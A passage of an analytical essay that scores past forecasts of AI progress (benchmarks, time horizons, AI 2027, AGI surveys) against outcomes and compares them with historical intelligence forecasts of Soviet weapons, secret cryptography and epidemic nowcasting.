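| Same survey | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| April 2025 | AI 2027: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| November to December 2025 | LEAP experts: LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
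| April to May 2026 | LEAP: longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 h, superforecasters 3.5 h, public 3 h | 3.1 h by 8 May | Public too low, others open |

### Competition mathematics

In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Steinhardt's forecasters, who were competing for prize money, expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Google researchers reported 50.3% with their Minerva model on 30 June 2022, almost three years earlier than the forecasters expected a score near that level.

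That day was also the contest's deadline. If the paper had come out a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, one score on one date is a poor test of a forecaster. The forecast for 2025 missed by too much for the timing of one paper to matter, since the best score at the end of 2024 was 94.8%. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus to predict that score, and their final combined forecast was 95%. The accuracy of that forecast isn't evidence of foresight, because users could revise it until the deadline.

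Forecasters who had just been surprised did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He slightly overestimated performance on MATH, where the score reached 69.6%, and slightly underestimated it on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Based on only these two benchmarks, he ranks Metaculus about level with himself, followed by the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, and last the crowd in his own contest. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so he judged its participants against what Metaculus users then expected for 2024.

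Some of these differences arose because some forecasters knew of recent results before others did. In the tournament's first round, around July 2022, superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% at about the same time. Steinhardt thinks the AI experts may have done better simply because they learned of Minerva before answering. One person who entered both competitions commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

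### The 2022 tournament

The tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Besides winning olympiad gold, AI did better than most participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. On average, experts had given these four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. All four surprises resulted from better language models, so they were not independent.

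The same forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy, so a general distrust of new technology does not explain their error on AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions favoured such rules, since many were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

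Forecasters may not have underestimated AI progress before then. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, published a month before Steinhardt's contest began. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected progress to be faster than it was.

### The expert panel

LiveCodeBench Pro Hard is a set of very difficult programming problems. LEAP's median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

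The error is smaller when counted in problems. The set had only 15, as a reader pointed out in a comment below the institute's post. The previous leaders had each solved one, the experts' 14% corresponds to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a score of 33% is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and models may do worse on later sets than GPT-5.2 did on the one from the third quarter of 2025. The forecast will still count as too low, because the institute will resolve the question at 33% or higher.

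Much of the error in the time-horizon forecast came instead from a starting figure that was already out of date. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest published 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to rise by 1.9 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May. Most of the rise expected over eight months thus appeared in 18 days. METR had tested the model in March, before anyone on the panel answered.

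The question stays open until the end of December. The METR chart that Naam reproduced puts Mythos Preview at about 4 hours, and if that value stands, all three groups' medians were too low.

LEAP also asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people at least 8 hours. The median expert said 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the same group's forecast for 2026. An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December requires a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. Reaching 8 hours from there takes 1.2 more doublings, but the experts' medians allow at least three years for that. They seem to have expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow to less than a quarter of its pace. Different experts may have determined the two medians, and tasks of 8 hours or more could be harder than a time horizon of exactly 8 hours,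 but neither seems likely to explain so large a change.

Superforecasters gave 2028 for the same milestone and the public gave 2037. The superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than the experts in 2022, but by 2026 they were slightly ahead of them. They had also changed their minds more. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, where 8 stands for a technology of the century such as electricity, their average expectation for AI by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

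### The AI Digest survey

People who answered the AI Digest's survey expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They still underestimated the combined revenue of three AI companies by almost half.

The forecast was too low partly because the survey used outdated data. It listed the companies' current annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, which included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the correct total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies that revenue would grow 3.4 times from the survey's figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated data can account for roughly two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose about 4.8 times.

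Some respondents forecasting Cybench scores expected companies to avoid publishing high ones, because evidence of hacking skill would bring more scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks they overestimated this reluctance. Their reasoning was reasonable, but it made their forecasts less accurate.

The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Several argued that developers tune their models for this test and that scores usually climb fast until a benchmark is nearly saturated. But when Epoch AI pooled the results of the many models it had run, those models together had solved only 87% of the problems. The median forecast of 88% therefore required a single model to solve more problems than all of them combined.

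Respondents also overestimated how worried the public would become. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. When the group compared its predictions for 2025 with events, it found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

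The group reached the 65% figure by averaging within categories first, because 7 of its 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | From 72% to 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
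| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Progress on METR's 80% time horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. Readers who relied on that curve expected much faster progress than the model implied.

The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research is the hardest to interpret. It was poor mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up already was in early 2025, when the scenario starts. The grade therefore reflects an overestimate made in April 2025 more than slow progress afterwards.

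Later evidence is mixed. One of the graders commented at Second Thoughts that revenue had got further ahead of the scenario and that valuations were now about on track. In the scenario, AI speeds up research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR's central figures for Anthropic imply about 1.7-fold in October, which is close, although METR's baseline already included some help from AI. However, the time-horizon trajectory that looked accurate in early 2026 reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. If Mythos Preview's 3.1-hour horizon doubled every four months from May, it would be about 12 hours by then. METR's tasks are too short to measure either value, but the prediction is probably far too high.

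The scenario was never the whole group's best guess. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that its timeline was close to the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. The group's timelines lengthened over 2025, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August 2026, after changing its model, the group reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its timelines had become slightly shorter.

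### Predictions by company leaders

Leaders of AI companies can see unreleased models, but their best-known predictions for 2025 were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman on agents joining the workforce. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are not a representative sample of what leaders say.

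The verdicts are also debatable. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's claim "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. By August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products. Amodei's prediction may therefore have come roughly true at his own company a year late, which is still a large error for a prediction about 2025.

Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and the same review marks this forecast as false. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, produced by a different model. If mathematicians accept the solution, McLau's general idea was about eight months early. A single miss at 60% also doesn't indicate poor judgement, since four in ten such forecasts should fail.

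Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, a date that has not yet arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%, using its own more precise definition. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said it would have been better if the company had also predicted intermediate steps, which outsiders could have checked sooner.

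Companies that raise money on the promise of rapid progress have a reason to predict early dates, so their leaders' errors are weak evidence about what insiders believe privately. The errors do show that access to unreleased models is not enough to produce good forecasts, especially of how quickly other people will adopt AI.

### Forecasts of AI forecasting

AI now competes in forecasting tournaments, and experts have disagreed about when it would match the best human forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* quoted estimates of 10 to 15 years from the statistician Nate Silver and one to two years from the economist Tyler Cowen.

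Cowen was much closer. In July 2026 the institute found no statistically significant difference between AI agents and skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the agents have "probably reached parity". A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best people. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

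The best human forecasters may still have a small lead over the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals scored 0.26 points more per question, which is far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

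### Late dates for general AI

Many of the forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be decades away. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' forecasts therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), and their overall chance probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

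LEAP defines AGI strictly. A system on the market must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It may cost at most five times as much as human labour. If AI meets the requirement for occupation i in year Tᵢ, then AGI arrives in

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose a forecaster expected AI to master mathematics in 2035 and the last remaining occupation, which would mark AGI, in 2050. If AI masters mathematics in 2026, the first forecast was nine years too late, but the second can still be right. The forecaster should change the AGI date only to the extent that the causes of the early result will also help AI master the last occupation sooner.

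Two people can therefore expect the same benchmark scores but different dates for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects it to take decades. They differ mainly over how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected them later.

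High scores also do little to change forecasters' views if the forecasters already expect them. In METR (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that above-human results on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would not be very informative, because many already expected AI to saturate it by 2027. Their views would have changed more if AI had outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects.

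The underestimates still matter, because a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong in the same direction, for the same reason, should suspect that longer forecasts share the fault. The slowdown implied by LEAP's time-horizon medians is a good place to check for this fault, since events will test that slowdown within a year or two. If models reach an 8-hour time horizon in 2027 and the experts barely change their AGI date, they will need to support that date with an argument that does not depend on slow progress in software.

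A weakness of LEAP's AGI question is that it asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it is built. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. It revised its post *Introducing LEAP* and the accompanying report because critics noticed that it had presented predictions of what others would conclude as the experts' own probabilities.

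### Old surveys and moving medians

Surveys of AI researchers can be out of date by the time they are published. The research group AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it 21 months later, in September 2026. Respondents answered before GPT-5, the olympiad gold and Mythos Preview. At the frontier's long-run pace of 12.5 ECI points a year, AI improved by about 22 points over those 21 months, roughly twice the gap in the median academic paper. The survey records opinion at the end of 2024, and a reader who treats it as current will probably be misled about how researchers have reacted to the past two years.

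*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in earlier surveys in the series moved from 2061, in a 2018 paper, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. It leaves open whether researchers had learned from events or were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 figure fits that habit, at 24 years, but the earlier one was 43 years away when the paper came out, so habit alone cannot explain both.

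Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so outdated forecasts are less of a problem there. The site's median dates for general AI have sometimes moved later while benchmark scores were rising, as the AI 2027 team's timelines did in 2025. This can happen when scores rise more slowly than forecasters expected, or when models prove less useful at work than their scores suggested.

A median also drifts later simply because time passes. Suppose forecasters spread their probability for the arrival of general AI evenly over the ten years from January 2026, which puts the median at January 2031. If it has not arrived by January 2028 and they learn nothing else, the median of the remaining years is January 2032. That one-year delay would reflect no news about the pace of AI.

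## Nuclear weapons, cryptography and epidemics

Outsiders can only partly check their beliefs about AI progress, because AI companies still hold most of the evidence. Three other technical fields have a fuller record. Governments have opened many of their Cold War files on nuclear weapons, cryptographers have published accounts of work they once kept secret, and delayed case reports from epidemics eventually arrive.

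### The first Soviet atomic bomb

After the United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, Americans disagreed widely about when the Soviet Union would have one. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it. They tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the American test.

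Intelligence analysts came closer, but their estimates got worse over time. The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the new CIA in 1947, was responsible for these estimates. The forecasts below come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb expected | Months too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | ORE | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 to 52 |
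| June 1947 | ORE, worst case | January 1950 at the earliest | 4 |
| December 1947 | ORE | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | At least 16 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 16 |
| July 1948 | ORE | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | 46 (10 for the earliest date) |

In July 1948, analysts at the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) thought the Soviet Union would most likely get its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. It tested one 14 months later. The analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate five days before the test. The same estimate appeared again in a paper dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test (Burr 2009).

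Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project. They had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers, but by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. The analysts turned to what they thought they could measure from a distance, above all uranium supplies. Pre-war geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the Americans and British had bought up supplies elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment, so a uranium shortage seemed certain to slow the Soviets. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

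The analysts did have indirect evidence. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, had no use except in making uranium metal, and shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a Soviet uranium plant. Wartime aerial photographs also supported the source's production figures. ORE calculated that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but set this result aside because the estimated ore reserves could not support that much production.

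Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that people trained in the sciences trusted survey data more than reports from spies. He adds that ORE may have paid too little attention to the Soviet bomb, since none of its roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to it.

The worst-case estimate of June 1947 was much more accurate than ORE's official estimates. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had just got a small experimental reactor running, as the Americans had in December 1942, and would now progress at the American pace. The Americans had then needed 31 months to reach their first test, so the worst case put the first Soviet test in January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946, according to The New York Review of Books, and the bomb followed 32 months later. The analysts were therefore almost exactly right about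 the pace, but their starting point was six months too late. ORE's main estimate was wrong by almost four years because the analysts did not believe the Soviets had enough uranium to keep up that pace.

New evidence did not improve forecasts as much as it should have. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) reproduces a memorandum from the summer of 1948 in which the CIA's director told Truman that previous estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. The CIA raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets might have by 1955, but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first one. The memorandum also mentions that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. That may have been accurate, but an impatient leader can be unhappy even with a project that is going quickly.

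The CIA also watched the wrong material. The Soviets needed large amounts of either heavy water or pure graphite to make plutonium. The CIA knew that they could make heavy water on a large scale, but not that they had chosen graphite for their reactor (Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*). ORE's analysts also thought that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project, and the CIA still held this view in July 1950, months after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing on the project's secrets. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

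### Detecting the test

The United States was much better at detecting the first Soviet atomic bomb than at predicting it. On 3 September 1949, five days after the test, an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. The CIA's director reported the contamination to Truman on 9 September (Foreign Policy). Laboratories analysed the debris, and he told the public about the test on 23 September.

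The public therefore learned of the test after 25 days, but would have learned of it much later without the planes. The system had run routinely only since that spring, and the Soviets had made no announcement. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the test might otherwise have remained a secret.

Some Americans then overestimated Soviet progress. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not begin producing them in quantity until 1953. The date the CIA had thought most likely for the first Soviet bomb was therefore badly wrong, but it was about right for mass production. People who judge AI can also underestimate or overestimate progress if they treat a first laboratory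 result and a widely used product as the same event.

ORE's mistake with the calcium is the part of this history most relevant to AI. The analysts knew which inputs a bomb required, estimated that the Soviets lacked one of them, and rejected good evidence of progress because it contradicted the estimate. An outsider who rules out a capability because a company has too few chips reasons the same way. Outsiders have often been wrong about how much computing power Anthropic's models took, as the company's December 2026 disclosure showed.

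Unlike the Soviet programme, which had no customers, an AI company usually sells access to its models within months of building them, and anyone can then test what they do. AI also has several competing developers, so one company's secrecy need not hide the frontier. But an unreleased model leaves nothing in the air for a plane to collect, and no single test marks its arrival.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

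In the early 1940s, the Soviets were outsiders to American nuclear research. American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover a form of fission, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

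Flyorov was right, but his knowledge was limited and his letter may have had little effect. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing a history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, found it unclear whether the letter alone would have made any difference. Soviet intelligence had separately obtained a secret British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says that Stalin may never have seen the letter. Flyorov had first written to Igor Kurchatov, later the head of the Soviet programme, and got no reply.

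The missing papers also had an innocent explanation. Soviet nuclear research had itself stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing other war work, and American physicists might have done the same. The strength of Flyorov's evidence can be written as a ratio:

P(no papers | secret bomb project) / P(no papers | physicists moved to other war work)

If both probabilities are high, the ratio is close to 1 and the silence is weak evidence. The physicists' earlier interest in fission made the secret project more plausible to begin with. Even so, Flyorov could infer from the silence only that a project probably existed, not how far the Americans had got. In April 1942 they had not yet built a working reactor.

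AI companies have also published less about their methods as the commercial stakes have risen, so their silence is even harder to interpret. A company may stop publishing on a subject because it has made a breakthrough, because it wants to protect an ordinary product, or because the research failed. It would be more informative if several companies stopped publishing on the same subject at once, particularly if the researchers stayed in their jobs. Outsiders now have better sources than Flyorov did, however, because AI researchers move between rival companies and sometimes talk to reporters.

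### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. US intelligence had overestimated the secret Soviet programme.

The belief in a missile gap had a reasonable origin. In the second half of 1957, the Soviets tested an ICBM and launched the first satellite. A draft in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the intelligence estimates of 1957–1960 contributed to the crisis, but argues that this surge of Soviet achievements caused it by impressing analysts, politicians and the public.

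By August 1960 the agencies still had no direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviets were making, and could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range, so they reasoned from what the Soviets could build and had an incentive to build. The three main views appear in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* and in CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last column compares the forecast for mid-1961 with the agencies' September 1961 estimate of 10 to 25 launchers, which was based on much better evidence.

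| Agency | Forecast for mid-1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 | Mid-1961 forecast divided by the September 1961 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | 8 to 20 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 | 6 to 15 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | 2 to 5 |

The Air Force gave the highest figures, and it stood to receive many of the missiles and bombers the United States would build in response. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest. With so little evidence, each service could believe what suited it, so the pattern does not prove that anyone was dishonest.

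Army intelligence had identified the main weakness at the time. Analysts had searched for launch sites and found none, which the other agencies treated as a lack of evidence. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of this was evidence that the missiles did not exist, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". A failed search should count for more if it was thorough. If there are ten sites and a search has an independent 30% chance of finding each, it will miss them all about 3% of the time. With a 5% chance for each site, that rises to about 60%.

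The agencies' coverage was improving quickly. The first American spy satellite to return photographs did so in August 1960, less than three weeks after the estimate. By September 1961, the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They had identified five confirmed or possible complexes, including two that nobody had suspected, and many suspected areas had turned out to be empty. According to an essay published by the CIA (1975), photographs, intercepted communications and human sources closed an "information gap" in late 1961.

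The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the agencies' explanation for the small number of missiles. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders probably decided to build only a few and develop a better model. The analysts had correctly judged that the Soviets could build ICBMs, but had not considered that Soviet leaders might prefer to wait for a better one. Soviet propaganda also encouraged the exaggeration.

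Despite the new evidence, Air Force intelligence still believed that the Soviets had had about 50 ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies now expected 75 to 125. The analysts had been more accurate about medium-range missiles. In 1960 they had forecast 250 launchers by mid-1961, and the new photographs supported an estimate of 250 to 300.

Similarly, outsiders may infer that an AI company has hidden models from what it could have built, what it would gain and what its leaders hint at. The people who told Axios that internal models were far more powerful had seen more than the missile analysts had, but they gave no scores, so outsiders who try to quantify the claim can err in either direction. Companies can also skip a model and wait for a better one, as the Soviets did with their missile.

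A government could bluff about its missiles for years because outsiders could not test them. An AI company that exaggerates a model's abilities has to explain the discrepancy if it releases the model and customers use it. Deep access, such as METR had at Anthropic, is the closest equivalent to the satellite photographs the United States took of the Soviet Union. But the United States did not need Soviet consent, whereas METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show.

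### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, which meant delivering it safely to everyone who needed it. Public-key cryptography removes this difficulty. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, found the main methods first. James Ellis showed in January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle, but had no practical way to build one. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. The sender encrypts a message m, written as a number, as

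c = mⁿ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who knows p and q can easily recover m, but working them out from n is extremely slow if they are large enough. Malcolm Williamson, a friend of Cocks, then found ways for two people to agree on a secret while communicating in the open. In the simplest version, both know a prime p and a number g. One sends gᵃ mod p, the other sends gᵇ mod p, and each can then calculate gᵃᵇ mod p, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly do.

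Researchers outside government discovered all of this independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea and the key exchange in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA in April 1977. It replaces the exponent n in Cocks's formula with a number the recipient can choose. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

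| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Lead | Outsiders learn of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | December 1997 |
| Encryption based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | December 1997 |
| Key exchange | 1974 | November 1976 | About 2 to 3 years | December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | By 1994 |

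The lead in key exchange depends on what counts as the discovery. Williamson had the idea in 1974 but doubted its security, and wrote up the simplest version only in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper appeared.

Outsiders thus caught up with GCHQ in 1976 and 1977, but did not know for another two decades that GCHQ had found the methods first. They could use the methods without knowing this, but anyone estimating how far ahead secret research is today needs a record of its past leads.

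Insiders who discover something first may also not be the first to turn it into products. GCHQ made little use of its discovery, which seemed impractical on the computers of the early 1970s. The open researchers came to the idea later but had more reason to develop it, because businesses would need to exchange secret messages with strangers.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The longest lead in the table is for differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. A good cipher scrambles the messages so thoroughly that no particular difference between the encrypted versions is much more common than the others. If one difference appears with a high probability, p, the attacker needs roughly 1/p pairs to see it, and can use it to work out parts of the key.

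By 1974, IBM's researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers. They were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and they chose its substitution tables to resist the attack. The National Security Agency, which advised on the design, also knew of the technique, and IBM agreed to keep the reasons for the design secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in a 1994 paper that his team had known about it, and explained that publishing the design criteria would have revealed a powerful attack on many other ciphers and weakened the American lead in cryptography.

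Outsiders could examine the finished cipher all that time. They could see that someone had chosen the tables carefully, but not why, and many wrongly suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. Critics had also complained, correctly, that the 56-bit key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

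Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full cipher needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, about 140 trillion, which made it impractical. Small changes to the tables would have made DES much weaker. The cipher therefore contained evidence of what its designers had known, but outsiders could recognise it only after rediscovering the attack.

Open research seems to have caught up in the 1990s, though nobody outside the agencies can give an exact date. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that the designers of DES had apparently not prepared for. In 1995 the US adopted as a standard the NSA's replacement for a flawed hash function, a tool for checking that data have not changed. The agency did not explain the flaw. In 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that worked on the original but not on the replacement. If their attack exploited the flaw the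 NSA had found, the agency had been at least three years ahead, a much shorter lead than it had with differential cryptanalysis.

These figures come only from leads that outsiders later discovered or that agencies chose to disclose. Any attack known only to the NSA would be missing from the record, so the average lead could be longer than in the known cases.

A released AI model may similarly contain techniques that its users cannot identify. They can measure its performance without learning how the company trained it or what the same technique could do in a larger model. But AI companies rarely keep a lead for as long as the NSA did. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1. This resembles the Soviet bomb more than Diffie and Hellman's rediscovery of GCHQ's work, because DeepSeek and the Soviet physicists already knew that what they were attempting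 was possible, while Diffie and Hellman did not.

Commercial pressure also shortens the lag before outsiders learn of an advance. GCHQ gained nothing by telling the public about its work, and its staff could not take their ideas to a competitor. AI companies' staff can, and the companies want customers, investors and recruits to know that they are ahead. But the companies have less reason to reveal a method that speeds up their own research, so outsiders should expect longer lags for such methods than for products.

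### Nowcasting an epidemic

Epidemiologists have the most developed methods for dealing with late information. A person falls ill, takes a test some days later, and waits for a laboratory and a health office to process the result. The latest counts are therefore always incomplete, and epidemiologists use a method called nowcasting to estimate the present situation from them.

The simplest method uses the share of cases that health offices normally report within d days, F(d). If n cases from a given day have arrived so far, the estimated total for that day is

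N = n / F(d)

If 300 case reports have arrived and 40% normally arrive by this point, the estimated total is 300/0.4, or 750. The invented figures below show what an official might see on a Sunday.

| Day of test | Reported by Sunday | Share normally reported by then | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 540 | 90% | 600 |
| Wednesday | 405 | 60% | 675 |
| Friday | 300 | 40% | 750 |

The raw counts fall by 44% between Monday and Friday, although the epidemic has grown by 25%. An official who read them without the correction would conclude that the epidemic was shrinking.

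A fixed delay causes a different error. Suppose every case takes D days to appear in reports and the number of new cases doubles every T days. The true number today is 2^(D/T) times the number in today's report, by the same arithmetic as for the reporting lag in AI. With a delay of 12 days and a doubling time of 3, the true number is 2⁴, or 16, times the reported one. If today's report shows 1,000 new cases, there are actually 16,000, so the report understates the number by 94%. If cases double only every 12 days, the same delay makes the report understate the number by half.

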